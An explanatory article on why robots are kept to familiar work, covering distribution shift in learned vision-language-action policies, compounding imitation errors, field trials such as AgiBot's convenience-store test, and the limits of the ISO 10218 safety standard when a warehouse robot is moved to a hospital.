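# Robots in unseen situations: why they are kept to familiar work, and what would let them leave it

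## Familiar and unfamiliar work, and the robots that do it

A robot is a programmable, powered mechanism that moves in two or more axes and carries out its tasks with some autonomy. This definition comes from *Human–robot interaction* (Riso and Adascalitei, 2024), a study of European workplaces that bases it on the definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Most robots work where the objects, the surroundings and the task hardly change from day to day. Unseen situations, which fall outside those conditions, are combinations of objects, surroundings, people or task that neither the robot's program nor its training data covers.

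*Taking control* (2019), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Surrey, sorted work into four types of process and matched robots to each. Repetitive processes are standard, frequent and highly predictable, and suit traditional caged robots or, at very high volumes, dedicated machinery. Repeaters are also predictable but occur less often, and the choice of robot depends on a comparison of costs and benefits. Strangers are rare, highly customised processes that often need specialised resources. Lloyd's expected cobots, robots that share a workspace with people without a fence, to do this work, provided that the variety does not overwhelm the analysis of, for example, camera images. Aliens are processes that are entirely new to the robot. Lloyd's judged robots and cobots unlikely to handle them "until much more sophisticated data analytics and learning have been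 developed".

Lloyd's cited no experiment or source for this last claim. It arrived at the four types by amending a 2018 economic model by Schmidt, in which the production method depends on volume: people at low volumes, cobots at slightly higher ones, traditional robots above that and full automation at the highest. Lloyd's objected that volume does not capture the variety that personalised products and services bring to the work. It also wrote that highly autonomous robots are meant for stranger and alien environments, which seems to conflict with its prediction that few will work there. The two statements are consistent only if designers build robots for alien work well before buyers trust robots to do it.

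The failure times in the same report come closest to testing the claim. Modern factory robots from the Japanese maker Fanuc were said to run for 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, and ST Robotics quoted 15,000 hours for its R12 arm in a workshop. Mobile robots in simulated urban combat and search and rescue averaged 24 hours in a 2004 analysis, up from eight hours in 2002. Fanuc's figures are more than 3,000 times the 2004 average, but unfamiliar surroundings don't explain the whole gap. Lloyd's noted that mobile robots are lighter and have less mechanical redundancy. The field figures are also more than twenty years old.

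### The older scheme behind the four types

Three of the four names come from British production engineering. Baudin (2013), in *Standard Work in Low-Volume/High-Mix Manufacturing*, credits "runner, repeater, stranger" to the manufacturer Lucas Industries, and Baudin (2014) dates the terms to about the 1980s. Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, trace the terms through the management literature. Parnaby used "regular runners", "irregular runners" and "strangers" in 1988 in work on just-in-time manufacturing. Armistead in 1996 defined runners as routine demand that needs predictable resources, repeaters as intermittent demand with partly known needs, and strangers as demand that is much harder to predict. Aitken and colleagues added aliens in 2003, for requests so infrequent or unfamiliar that existing knowledge generally does not apply.

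The older scheme sorts orders as a guide to organising the factory. Baudin gives each runner a dedicated line, each family of repeaters a flexible line, and the strangers a job shop, where machines are grouped by function and each job takes its own route. Skilled craftspeople usually build the strangers directly from engineering drawings, because nobody can assume they know enough about a one-off product to write workable instructions. Even so, Baudin expects mistakes and rework. Lloyd's assigned strangers to cobots, but most cobots depend on the detailed instructions that a one-off lacks.

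An order of standard boxes in an odd combination can also be alien to a factory's planners but ordinary for its robots. Conversely, a product that the factory ships every hour may arrive with a glossy new label that the robot's camera cannot read. How often an order recurs is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot has handled its contents before. The older literature is more useful on how to respond to unfamiliar orders. Alves and Ritchie point out that an organisation must either accept or turn away strangers and aliens, and that if it accepts one, it can later offer the new process to other customers. Alien work can become routine in this way, once someone has done it for the first time.

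### Three kinds of robot and what each has "seen"

Lloyd's reasoned that things never seen before must be outside a robot's area of expertise. Whether that is true depends on how the robot gets its movements.

A programmed arm repeats positions that a person has entered or taught. *Principles to support safe design of collaborative robotic systems* (2022), from the Centre for Work Health and Safety in New South Wales, describes traditional industrial robots as unaware of their environment, which is why employers have to keep people strictly apart from them. For such an arm, a familiar situation is one the programmer provided for, and it cannot adapt to any other. If a bracket sits three centimetres to the left of its fixture, the arm still moves to the programmed position and closes its gripper on air.

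A sensor-guided cobot measures part of its surroundings and adjusts. A camera may locate a part on a tray, and force sensors may stop the arm when it touches someone. Setting one up can be quick. *How robots work alongside humans*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, describes cobots that a worker programs by moving the arm through the task by hand. "Seen before" now covers a range of conditions, such as any position on the tray for any of six known parts, and the engineer who set up the cobot can usually write that range down. A seventh part falls outside it. The sensors that protect people do not widen the range, since they detect a body or a contact, not whether the part is the right one.

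The third kind of robot gets its movements from a learned policy. A policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into movements. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted until the outputs match a set of examples, called the training data. These examples might be recordings of people steering an arm through thousands of picks, each with the camera images, the arm's position and the movement the person chose. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a model trained on images and text. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the gauze in the tray", and outputs movements. Many learned policies compute *π*(*a* | *o*, *l*), the probability of each movement *a* given the observation *o* and the instruction *l*.

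Nobody can list what is familiar to a learned policy the way an engineer can list six parts. If the training data contain white mugs but no blue ones, the robot may still pick up a blue mug, because the policy produces some movement for every image and the movement for a blue mug may be close to the right one. The movement may also be wrong, and only a trial will show whether it is. Engineers call a difference between the conditions in the training data and those at work a distribution shift. Formally, the observations *o* and instructions *l* follow different probability distributions in training and at work: *P*<sub>train</sub>(*o*, *l*) ≠ *P*<sub>work</sub>(*o*, *l*).

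These kinds overlap, because "cobot" describes where a robot works and "learned policy" describes how its movements are produced. The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) notes that some cobots rely on complex deterministic programs while others increasingly use machine learning and computer vision. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the word "cobot" alone how a machine will respond to an unfamiliar object.

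### What robots mostly do today

In *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026), IFR counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, 24% more than the year before, and transport and logistics took the largest share. Riso and Adascalitei report that even among large companies in the EU, about one in five used industrial robots and one in ten used service robots in 2022.

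Cobots have spread more slowly than some forecasters expected. In 2019 Lloyd's reported a prediction that they would make up 34% of the robotics market by 2025, up from 3% at the time. The IFR found that they made up 10.5% of the industrial robots installed in 2023, though the two percentages may not measure quite the same market. Their typical work also differs from the work with strangers that Lloyd's described for them. The IFR recommends cobots for tedious, repetitive jobs that need neither very high speed nor human dexterity, such as fetching parts, feeding machines, holding heavy pieces in position and driving screws.

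Many cobots share a space with people without collaborating with them. EU-OSHA distinguishes three arrangements. In coexistence, a person and a robot share a space but no task, as when a worker passes a mail robot in a corridor. In cooperation, they do separate tasks toward the same goal, as when a robot lays out parts for an assembler. In collaboration, they share a single task, such as lifting and positioning a heavy object. IFR's *What are cobots?* adds responsive collaboration, in which the robot adapts to a person's movements in real time. It also shows that the need for sensors and built-in safety features rises with each level.

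The most common ways of working with cobots demand little of the robot. IFR's members told it that robots and employees most often work alongside each other and complete their tasks in sequence (*Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots*, 2020). EU-OSHA, citing a 2024 IFR paper, still describes a large share of cobots as not engaged in true collaboration, though it gives no percentage. A cobot that waits while a worker loads a part hardly has to respond to the worker's movements, so years of doing this without trouble are weak evidence that it could hand instruments to a hurried nurse.

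### A warehouse robot proposed for a hospital

Suppose a company runs a mobile arm, an arm on a wheeled base, in a warehouse, where it makes 500 picks a day. All figures in this example are assumed. The robot works without a fence, so it is a cobot. A VLA controls the arm, taking a line of text from the order system and images from the cameras and outputting the movements. The stock is mostly rigid cartons in uniform bins under steady light, and the few people nearby are familiar with the robot.

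A hospital now proposes to put the same robot in a supply room, where it would pick dressings, syringes and fluids for the wards. The robot would still take items from shelves and put them in a tray, but the room is narrower, the shelves are fuller, and nurses come in at all hours to fetch things themselves. The IFR also notes that separate ISO standards cover robots that work with people in healthcare, so the robot would need a new assessment of its limits of use. These limits are a written statement of the tasks, objects, places, people and conditions for which the robot has been assessed.

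"New to the robot" can mean several things in that room, and a deployer has to ask about each.

| Kind of novelty | Example in the supply room |
|---|---|
| Appearance | The usual gloves arrive in a carton of a different colour |
| Object | The shelf holds coiled catheters, which the warehouse never stocked |
| Position | Packs lie on their sides at the back of a deep shelf |
| Instruction | A nurse types "something for a nosebleed" where the warehouse system sent a product name |
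| Physical properties | A bag of saline looks like a familiar flat pack but sags when the gripper lifts it |
| People's behaviour | A nurse reaches across the moving arm to grab a dressing |
| Whole task | Staff ask the robot to find and remove expired stock |

How much each of these matters depends on the robot. A programmed arm without a camera would be unaffected by a new carton colour but would fail if the packs were lying on their sides. A sensor-guided cobot might locate the displaced packs but fail when the colour changes, if its software finds cartons by colour. No row of the table is enough to predict how the VLA will perform. Several kinds of novelty will usually occur together. For example, the saline bag that sags may also lie at the back of the shelf, with a nurse's arm in the way.

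Performance can drop even when every item is familiar. Suppose the robot was trained on both rigid packs and soft, transparent pouches, and fails on 1% of the packs and 20% of the pouches. In the warehouse, 10 of the 500 daily picks are pouches, so it fails about 7 times a day, 5 times on packs and twice on pouches. In the hospital, 200 of the 500 are pouches, so it fails about 43 times a day, 3 times on packs and 40 times on pouches. This change in the mix of items is a distribution shift, even though none of the items is new. The warehouse's overall task success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task, was 98.6%. A hospital manager who relied on that figure would have expected about 7 failures a day.

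### Failing at the task and causing an injury

The task success rate does not measure injury. A robot that closes its gripper beside a pouch and sends the tray out empty has failed, but nobody is hurt. If it delivers the right syringes but traps a nurse's hand against the shelf on the way, the record may still show a successful pick. EU-OSHA lists collisions, crushing between the robot and fixed structures, sharp or heavy tools, and objects that fly out of a defective gripper among the physical risks of cobots, and any of these can accompany a completed task. Limits on speed and force reduce the harm from a contact whether or not the pick succeeds, but they do not help it succeed. A hospital also has to consider that a failed task can injure someone without any contact, when the robot supplies the wrong item and a ward uses it.

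Accident statistics are little help in judging how safe robots are at unfamiliar work. Lloyd's cites 38 robot-related accidents reported to the US safety regulator between 1984 and 2017, 27 of them fatal, and compares them with 4,585 workplace deaths in the United States in 2013. The comparison doesn't account for how many people worked near robots or for how long. The accident figures also cover mostly fenced machines doing familiar tasks, since traditional systems made up 98% of the robots delivered in 2015. One expert Lloyd's interviewed said there were too few cobots to yield accident statistics. Another observed that safety tests on cobots tend to use adult men, so a robot that passed them may not be safe around older people or children.

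## What robots do when a situation is new to them

A programmed arm, a sensor-guided cobot and a robot with a learned policy might all fail at the same hospital shelf, but for different reasons. Staff will notice some of these failures much sooner than others.

### Programmed arms and sensor-guided robots

A programmed arm follows its stored path whatever is in front of it. If something is already where the arm sets cartons down, the arm puts the next carton on top of it. The programmer can add an interlock, a signal that must arrive before the next movement starts, but only for problems they anticipated. The arm's failures are at least repeatable, so an engineer can usually trace the cause.

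More advanced robots can fail like this too when part of their work follows a fixed procedure. In June 2026 eight G2 robots, wheeled humanoids from the Chinese maker AgiBot, began loading, unloading and testing tablets at a Longcheer factory in Jiangxi. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智元「精靈G2」到龍旗科技工廠直播「上班」，負責平板產線質檢* (2026), the conveyor belt did not respond in time to a request from one of the robots on the first afternoon. The previous tablet was still in place when the robot put the next one down, as its procedure prescribed, and the tablets piled up. AgiBot reported a success rate of 99.97% over 23,384 operations by the second day, or about seven failures. Its project director blamed friction between two industrial systems and denied that the robot had made an operating error. That distinction matters little to a buyer, because the robot followed its procedure and the result was still wrong.

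A sensor-guided robot checks part of its surroundings before acting, so it can fail in two further ways. Recognition software typically scores an object against each of its categories and picks the category with the highest score. If the software has six categories, a seventh kind of object gets one of the six labels, and the robot grips and delivers it as if the label were right. To prevent this, the engineer can set a minimum score below which the robot halts. Raising the minimum lets fewer wrong items through but also makes the robot halt for harmless differences, such as a printed label turned to the wall.

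Staff notice straight away when a robot stops, although stopping can also cause harm. If it misclassifies an item instead, they may not notice until someone opens the tray. In the supply room, a bag of saline in a new concentration could look almost identical to the usual one, and the robot would pick it and record a success.

A robot also stops only for what its sensors detect. *Expect the Unexpected* (2021), an article on robot failures, describes a hypothetical robot assistant in a shopping mall whose faulty sensor no longer detects people or obstacles, and whose self-diagnosis finds nothing wrong. The article argues that better design will never eliminate unexpected failures, because people and surroundings keep changing.

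### A learned policy always outputs a movement

A learned policy has no category for "none of these" unless its designers add one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, describe how this works in *π*<sub>0.5</sub>, a VLA that they studied in detail. The calculation starts from random numbers, *A*<sup>0</sup>, and adjusts them in small steps:

*A*<sup>*τ*+*δ*</sup> = *A*<sup>*τ*</sup> + *δv*

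Here *τ* runs from 0 to 1, *δ* is the size of each step, and *v* is a correction that the network computes from the camera images and the instruction. When *τ* reaches 1, the numbers are the robot's next few movements. The calculation produces movements for any image, including one of an empty room.

The policy's probabilities do not show whether a situation is new. For every observation *o* and instruction *l*, the probabilities *π*(*a* | *o*, *l*) of all possible movements *a* add up to one, whether or not the training data contained anything like *o*. A high probability means only that one movement is more likely than the others under the policy. The policy can therefore assign a high probability to a wrong movement when the robot faces an object unlike any in the training data.

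In *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a survey of the field, Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainty caused by noise, such as a blurred image, from uncertainty caused by a lack of data or knowledge. Better sensors can reduce noise, but they can't make up for missing data or knowledge. The survey also reports that robots often lack explicit mechanisms for estimating risk and for using uncertainty to decide when to act. Engineers can add such mechanisms from outside, but buyers should not assume that a policy comes with one.

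The survey also explains why robots can have trouble with objects that resemble familiar ones. A policy that has learned to grasp mugs may struggle with a bottle or a bowl because, although the task is the same, a different shape may need a different grip, force or approach. Mehta and colleagues note that policies which model a range of possible movements cope better with small variations and noise, but that this does not fully solve the problem of fundamentally new situations.

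### How small errors compound

Many learned policies start from imitation, and the recordings they learn from mostly show the task going well. This becomes a problem once the robot is slightly off course. In the supply room it might happen like this:

1. The robot reaches for a saline bag and closes its gripper a centimetre too far to the left. With a rigid carton the error would not have mattered.
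2. The bag sags to one side as it leaves the shelf. The people in the recordings gripped their packs near the middle, so the training data contain no similar view.
3. The policy outputs a movement anyway, and in this unfamiliar state the movement is more likely to be wrong.
4. The bag swings against the edge of the shelf. The next image is even further from anything in the recordings, and the next error is likelier still.

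A robot's errors can compound because each movement changes what its camera sees next. By contrast, when a program misreads one patient's X-ray, the mistake doesn't affect the next X-ray it receives.

A small risk at each step builds up quickly. Suppose that at each step the robot has a 0.1% chance of leaving the states its training data cover, and that it never gets back. At ten steps a second, a 50-second pick takes 500 steps. The chance of leaving those states during the pick is 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 39%. The table gives the same calculation for picks of other lengths.

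| Steps in the task | Chance of leaving familiar states | Average number of steps spent outside them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5 |
| 250 | 22% | 29 |
| 500 | 39% | 107 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 |

Lengthening a task from 250 to 500 steps less than doubles the chance that the robot leaves familiar states, but nearly quadruples the time it spends in unfamiliar ones. A robot that performs well on short picks may therefore do much worse on a long task made up of the same movements.

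Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version of this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as follows:

*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *T*²*ε*

*J* is the expected total cost of a task of *T* steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The demonstrator is *π*\* and the learned policy is *π*. The error rate *ε* is how often the policy departs from the demonstrator's choice in the states that the demonstrator visits. The extra cost can grow with the square of *T* because a first mistake can happen at any of *T* steps and can spoil up to *T* steps after it. With 500 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost can reach 250, half the maximum possible cost.

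The formula gives an upper limit, which Ross and colleagues point out some problems do reach. In many tasks, mistakes do less harm. If engineers measure the error rate in the states that the policy itself gets into, and a mistake would add at most *u* to the cost if a demonstrator took over after it, the total extra cost is at most *uTε*. This limit grows in proportion to the length of the task as long as *u* stays small. Whether *u* stays small depends on the objects as well as the robot, because a robot can pick up a box of gloves that slips back into its bin but can't repair a glass ampoule it has broken.

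For robot arms, the error can grow much faster than the square of the number of steps. An arm's position is continuous, so a policy is nearly always slightly off, and what matters is whether these small errors grow. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that in the worst case the error can grow as 2<sup>*H*</sup> over *H* steps, doubling at every step.

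One common remedy is action chunking, in which the policy outputs *k* movements at once and the robot carries them all out before the policy computes more. The worst-case growth of errors over *H* steps falls to roughly (*k* + 1)<sup>*H*/*k*</sup>. Over 20 steps, the factor is about a million for single movements and 121 for chunks of ten. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes the benefit to stability, the tendency of a controlled system to damp small deviations. Having fewer decisions to get wrong does not fully explain the benefit, because a policy that recomputed every movement from an earlier observation performed about as well as one that used chunks.

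Chunking makes a robot slow to react to changes in its surroundings, because the policy does not use new images until the chunk is finished. If a bag starts to slip at the second of ten movements, the robot still makes the other eight. Chunking also relies on objects staying stable, which unfamiliar ones may not do. A bag of liquid, for example, swings where a carton would stay still.

### Accidental cues and ignored instructions

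A policy can also be wrong from its first movement. Training favours any pattern that predicts the demonstrator's choice, including patterns that hold only by accident. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a case in which the word "red" went together with a downward movement during training. When the experimenters placed the red object on top, the word still triggered the downward movement. In another layout, the policy grasped the top object even though the instruction named the other one. The tests used only movements the models had already learned, so poor motor skill cannot explain the failures.

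Zhang and colleagues looked for the same habit in six VLAs, using LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models closed it almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, *π*<sub>0.5</sub>, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

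To find out what the policies were relying on, Zhang and colleagues then left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. The new instruction had almost no effect on three models (OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA), which still went to the location from the scene's original task. *π*<sub>0</sub>, *π*<sub>0</sub>-FAST and usually *π*<sub>0.5</sub> did respond to the new name, but they went to where that object had stood in its own training scenes.

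The result for *π*<sub>0.5</sub> is surprising because the network had located the moved object. Its internal attention weights, which determine how strongly one part of the input affects another, linked the object's name to its new position. Zhang and colleagues therefore blocked two routes inside the network, one at a time. They counted successes more strictly this time, and the unmodified network succeeded in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route from the instruction through the image reduced this to zero. Blocking the direct route from the instruction to the movement raised it to 64, because that route had been pulling the arm back to the old location.

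In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with that direct route blocked. When everything is in its usual place, both routes lead to the same spot. A robot can therefore work for months in a tidy warehouse without anyone discovering that it partly relies on where things used to be.

A policy may also ignore the instruction altogether. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instructions from LIBERO tasks and found that OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of them, compared with 97.1% when it had instructions. *π*<sub>0.5</sub> completed 51.7% without instructions and 96.9% with them. When the researchers gave new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes, *π*<sub>0.5</sub> carried out the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the old one in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT did the new task in 0.4% and the old one in 78.6%.

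Two further results from Fang and colleagues suggest that the training data is the cause. When they removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. In the part of LIBERO that uses one scene for many goals, success without instructions fell to about 10% or less. The image alone does not identify the task there, so the policies had to learn to use the instructions.

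*APT* (2026) puts this into mathematics. Let *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) be the uncertainty that remains about the instruction *ℓ* once the scene *v* is known. If it is at most *ε*, then

*L*<sub>VLA</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>VA</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>VLA</sub> + *ε*

where *L*<sub>VLA</sub> is the lowest training error of a policy that uses the instruction and *L*<sub>VA</sub> that of a policy that only uses images. When the scene almost determines the task, ignoring the instruction costs almost nothing in training, and *APT* argues that training tends towards this simpler solution. *LangForce* (2026) reports a matching experiment. A model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for the same kind of model with them.

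The warehouse in the running example could easily produce this kind of data. If each bin holds one product, the image of the bin almost determines the pick, and the order system's text adds little. On a crowded hospital shelf, though, a nurse's words may be the only way to tell two sizes of syringe apart. The robot's success rate in the warehouse would not show whether it uses the words it is given.

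Most of this evidence comes from simulated tasks and from models given extra training on a small set of scenes, so the percentages will not carry over to a particular commercial robot. The weakness can be partly corrected without retraining. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct one, which raised *π*<sub>0.5</sub>'s success rate on tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

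### AgiBot's robots in a Shanghai store

On 2 and 3 November 2026, AgiBot put six G2 robots to work for 24 hours in a convenience store in Shanghai's Xuhui district. The store served real customers, and the livestream drew more than two million views. According to AgiBot's own results, published in ITHome's Chinese news report of 4 November, *6 台智元机器人直播在便利店 24 小时打工，4 台成功“转正”*, the robots completed 1,730 tasks: 683 customer greetings, 369 item retrievals and deliveries, 277 shelf inspections and restocking jobs, 147 coffees, 128 table cleanings and 126 hot-food orders. Greetings, which require no handling of goods, made up almost 40% of the tasks.

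AgiBot ran the trial as a probation period, and four of the six robots passed. The restocking robot failed because it showed too little initiative and could not keep up with the store. The cleaning robot failed during the night shift, when it found the rubbish bin full, left its set route and ran out of the store. AgiBot concluded that the robot's job rules needed readjusting.

Other outlets added details that are not in the ITHome report. Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, wrote that the robot failed to return to its position. Báo Mới's *1.730 nhiệm vụ trong 24 giờ*, a Vietnamese report that relies on the technology site TechSpot, says the bin was in the robot's path. Both details are unconfirmed, and the second affects the diagnosis. If the bin blocked the way, the robot failed at navigation, but if the bin was merely full, the robot could not carry out the next step of its task and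 did something unrelated. ITHome gives no technical cause. The remark about job rules may point to a fault in the software that plans the work, but a learned policy could also have sent the robot through the door.

The robots coped better with some of the difficulties testers set for them. According to World Journal's *6機器人便利店打工 煮咖啡、理貨都行 200萬人在線「監工」*, the testers mixed sugar-free cola with the ordinary kind, jumbled a rack of chewing gum, and blocked the aisle with their bodies or cardboard boxes. The robots identified the right cola, sorted the rack, and stopped and then found another way round the obstacles. Soft cakes were harder to handle because a loose grip dropped them and a tight one could crush them. A shared planning system assigned the work and, after each result, decided whether a robot should continue, correct itself or hand over to another.

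The robots handled a stranger who stood in the aisle to test them, but one robot left the building because of a full bin, which people would consider far more ordinary. A deployer who judges novelty by what would surprise a human worker will therefore miss some of the situations a robot can't handle.

Nobody outside AgiBot can work out the six robots' task success rate, because the 1,730 tasks are only the completed ones and the number of attempts is missing. The Russian report *Гуманоидные роботы AgiBot G2 целый день работали в круглосуточном магазине* adds that AgiBot did not disclose how often operators intervened, and that the stream showed delays and repeated attempts. Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026), from Hungary, describes the event as good advertising rather than a serious experiment, and notes that AgiBot did not say how many people had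 prepared the robots. ITHome also reports AgiBot's claim that G2 robots in a real store found the causes of their failures and adjusted without human demonstrations or debugging. Checking that claim would require a record of interventions.

The same model has a much better record at fixed work. In April 2026 AgiBot reported that it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at Longcheer's tablet factory, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). This is also a company figure, and the tasks differ, so the two trials do not measure how much the change of surroundings affected performance. Still, the error-free factory record was a poor guide to the robot's performance at the bin.

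### Incidents in public places

*Expect the Unexpected* lists three earlier cases. In 2016 a security robot in a shopping mall ran over a child and kept going. In 2017 a patrol robot rolled into a fountain, and in 2020 a delivery robot got stuck on a pavement until someone rescued it. The article gives no technical cause or official finding for any of them. The security robot may have failed to detect the child, or detected the child and responded wrongly. Each problem would need a different fix, and only an investigation with access to the robot's records could determine which one occurred.

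Such records rarely become public. *Expect the Unexpected* complains that robot companies seem to put appearing perfect ahead of communicating openly, which makes it hard to learn how their robots fail. Neither the accident statistics nor the published cases can show how often unfamiliar situations lead to injury, but the cases suggest questions to ask a supplier, such as what the robot does after it touches someone it did not detect.

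### Recovery that nobody programmed

Some robots recover from events nobody programmed them to handle. In April 2026 Generalist, a robotics company, announced a model called GEN-1 and described a robot sorting car parts into kits. When something bumped a washer out of its grip, the robot sometimes put the washer down and grasped it again. At other times it pushed the washer partly into a slot to get a better hold, or used its other hand. Generalist says these behaviours lie well outside the training data. It also reports an average success rate of 99% on tasks where its earlier models reached 64%, after about one hour of robot data for each task.

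If the description is accurate, it is evidence that a learned policy can do more than replay its recordings. It also fits the theory of compounding error. A robot that can return to a familiar state within a few steps does little harm with each mistake, and its errors have little chance to build up.

The evidence is still thin, because Generalist is making these claims about its own product and does not say how often the washer recoveries succeeded. Its claim that the recoveries lie outside the training data is also hard to check. GEN-1 learned from more than half a million hours of physical interaction data, collected largely from wearable devices on people doing millions of activities. People often fumble and regrasp small objects, so the data may well contain similar movements by human hands.

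Recovering a dropped washer also differs from handling new situations in general. The task, parts and workbench were all familiar, and the robot only had to get the washer back into its hand. The robot facing the full bin in Shanghai could not return to a familiar state by gripping better. It needed a different plan, such as fetching a new bag or calling a member of staff. Similarly, dexterity does not help a robot choose the right item when a nurse types "something for a nosebleed".

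Generalist acknowledges that some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that improvised behaviour can be "a liability". One of its examples is a robot that shakes a bag to settle the object inside, which is a clever solution for a bag of washers but could break the contents of a bag of glass ampoules.

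## Setting the limits of use: safety rules, liability, insurance and cost

Before a company moves a robot to new work, it has to decide whether the existing risk assessment still applies. It can check the new work against the robot's limits of use if they are precise. "Suitable for picking in logistics and healthcare" would cover almost any picking job, but a hospital manager could quickly spot a mismatch with "rigid cartons of 0.1 to 3 kg, from open bins, under steady light".

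### Comparing the hospital with the warehouse

The simplest method is to list the old limits beside the new context. The entries below are assumed, like the other figures in the hospital example.

| Line | Limits written for the warehouse | What the supply room requires | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick one product, named by the order system, and place it in a tray | The same, but nurses also type requests in their own words | Partial |
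| Objects | Rigid cartons of 0.1 to 3 kg | Cartons, soft pouches, coiled catheters, bags of fluid, glass ampoules | Cartons only |
| Place | Aisles at least 1.5 m wide, open bins, no public access | A 1.1 m aisle, deep shelves, a door onto a ward corridor | No |
| People | Trained adult staff, seldom within reach of the arm | Hurried nurses, agency staff on their first shift, now and then a lost visitor | No |
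| Conditions | Steady light, dry floor, a technician on site | Lights that switch off at night, wet floors after cleaning, no technician after 6 p.m. | No |

If there is a mismatch, the hospital can still go ahead with the move by changing the room to fit the limits, paying for a new assessment that extends them, or leaving that part of the work to people. Keeping the lights on costs very little. Staff could store fluids in stiff trays and keep fetching catheters themselves. A lock on the door would keep out visitors but not the hurried nurses, so the "people" line needs a new assessment in any case.

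Some companies already set limits like these by location. *Advanced robotic automation* (Heinold, Rosen and Wischniewski, 2023), a report for EU-OSHA, compared 11 uses of robots and AI at nine companies. One of the companies, an American start-up, fits excavators with equipment to dig trenches by themselves. The excavators can do this in fields with nothing buried in them, but in towns, where there are water pipes and telephone cables underground, a person still has to intervene and control them.

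The limits should also name the version of the policy. If a supplier retrains the robot on catheters, that produces a different policy, which may perform differently on the old cartons.

### Hazards that nobody listed

In a risk assessment, the assessor lists each foreseeable hazard, estimates how badly and how often it could injure someone, and chooses a measure to reduce the risk. A situation that nobody foresaw is not on the list, so nobody estimates its risk or chooses a measure to reduce it.

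People who know the room are already familiar with many situations that are new to the robot. The robot's training data may contain no bags of saline, but any nurse could tell the assessor that the shelves are full of them. An assessor who spends a few night shifts in the supply room and asks what usually goes wrong will therefore write a much better list of situations the robot may meet.

The list will still be incomplete, because hazards depend on combinations of conditions. Suppose the room holds 200 products, and each can lie in six positions, under four kinds of lighting, with five arrangements of people nearby. There are then 24,000 combinations. At 500 picks a day, trying each one once would take 48 days, and a single attempt gives little evidence of how often the robot would fail. The count also leaves out any conditions the assessor didn't think to vary.

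An assessor can avoid part of this problem by starting from what the robot can physically do. A learned policy outputs a movement for any image, so the assessor can assume that the arm might move anywhere within its reach, at the highest speed its safety functions allow, and drop whatever it is holding. A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as a speed limit. The assessor then lists hazards such as the arm swinging towards a nurse while holding a glass ampoule, whatever the cause, and the limits on force and distance have to make the risk tolerable.

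This approach works for collisions and dropped objects but not for wrong deliveries. The hospital would need a separate check for those, such as a barcode scan before the tray leaves the room.

### What ISO 10218 covers

The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, divides safety duties between the robot's manufacturer and the integrator, the company that combines the robot with a gripper, a task and a workplace. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the manufacturer's duties and treats the robot as an incomplete machine, since its hazards vary with its use. The manufacturer must assess the robot's risks, provide safety functions such as an emergency stop, verify that they work, and supply a handbook that covers the intended use. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part, requires the integrator to assess the whole application, including contact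 between its moving parts and the people beside it.

Both parts of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in February 2025 and replaced editions from 2011. They absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a space with people. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because, in ISO's view, only an application can be collaborative. A robot's safety record in one workplace therefore does not show that it is safe in another.

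The definition of an application includes the robot system, the task program, the supporting equipment and the workpieces, which are the objects the robot handles. An arm that switches from picking cartons to picking bags of saline is therefore arguably part of a different application, even if the hardware is unchanged.

The standard covers hazards from the robot's intended use and from specified kinds of misuse that the manufacturer or integrator can reasonably foresee. A nurse who reaches across the moving arm for a dressing is misusing the robot. Someone familiar with busy wards would expect this, but an integrator who has worked only in warehouses might not. The standard does not cover misuse that nobody could reasonably foresee, so a certificate of conformity is weak evidence that a robot will be safe in unseen situations.

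Moving a robot can also take it outside ISO 10218, which applies to industrial environments, meaning workplaces where the public is excluded or not reasonably expected to be present. Warehouses and laboratories qualify. Both parts of the standard exclude medical and healthcare uses, service robots in places open to the public, hazards related to hygiene requirements, and hazards created by mounting an arm on a moving base. The mobile arm in the example therefore needed further rules for its moving base even in the warehouse, such as ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

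Whether ISO 10218 covers the supply room is debatable. The robot does not treat patients, only staff are supposed to enter, and ISO states that automating a laboratory does not count as a medical or healthcare use. But the stock goes to patients and has to stay clean. If the robot carries its tray into the corridor, where it will meet patients and visitors, ISO 10218 clearly no longer applies and the robot needs a different standard.

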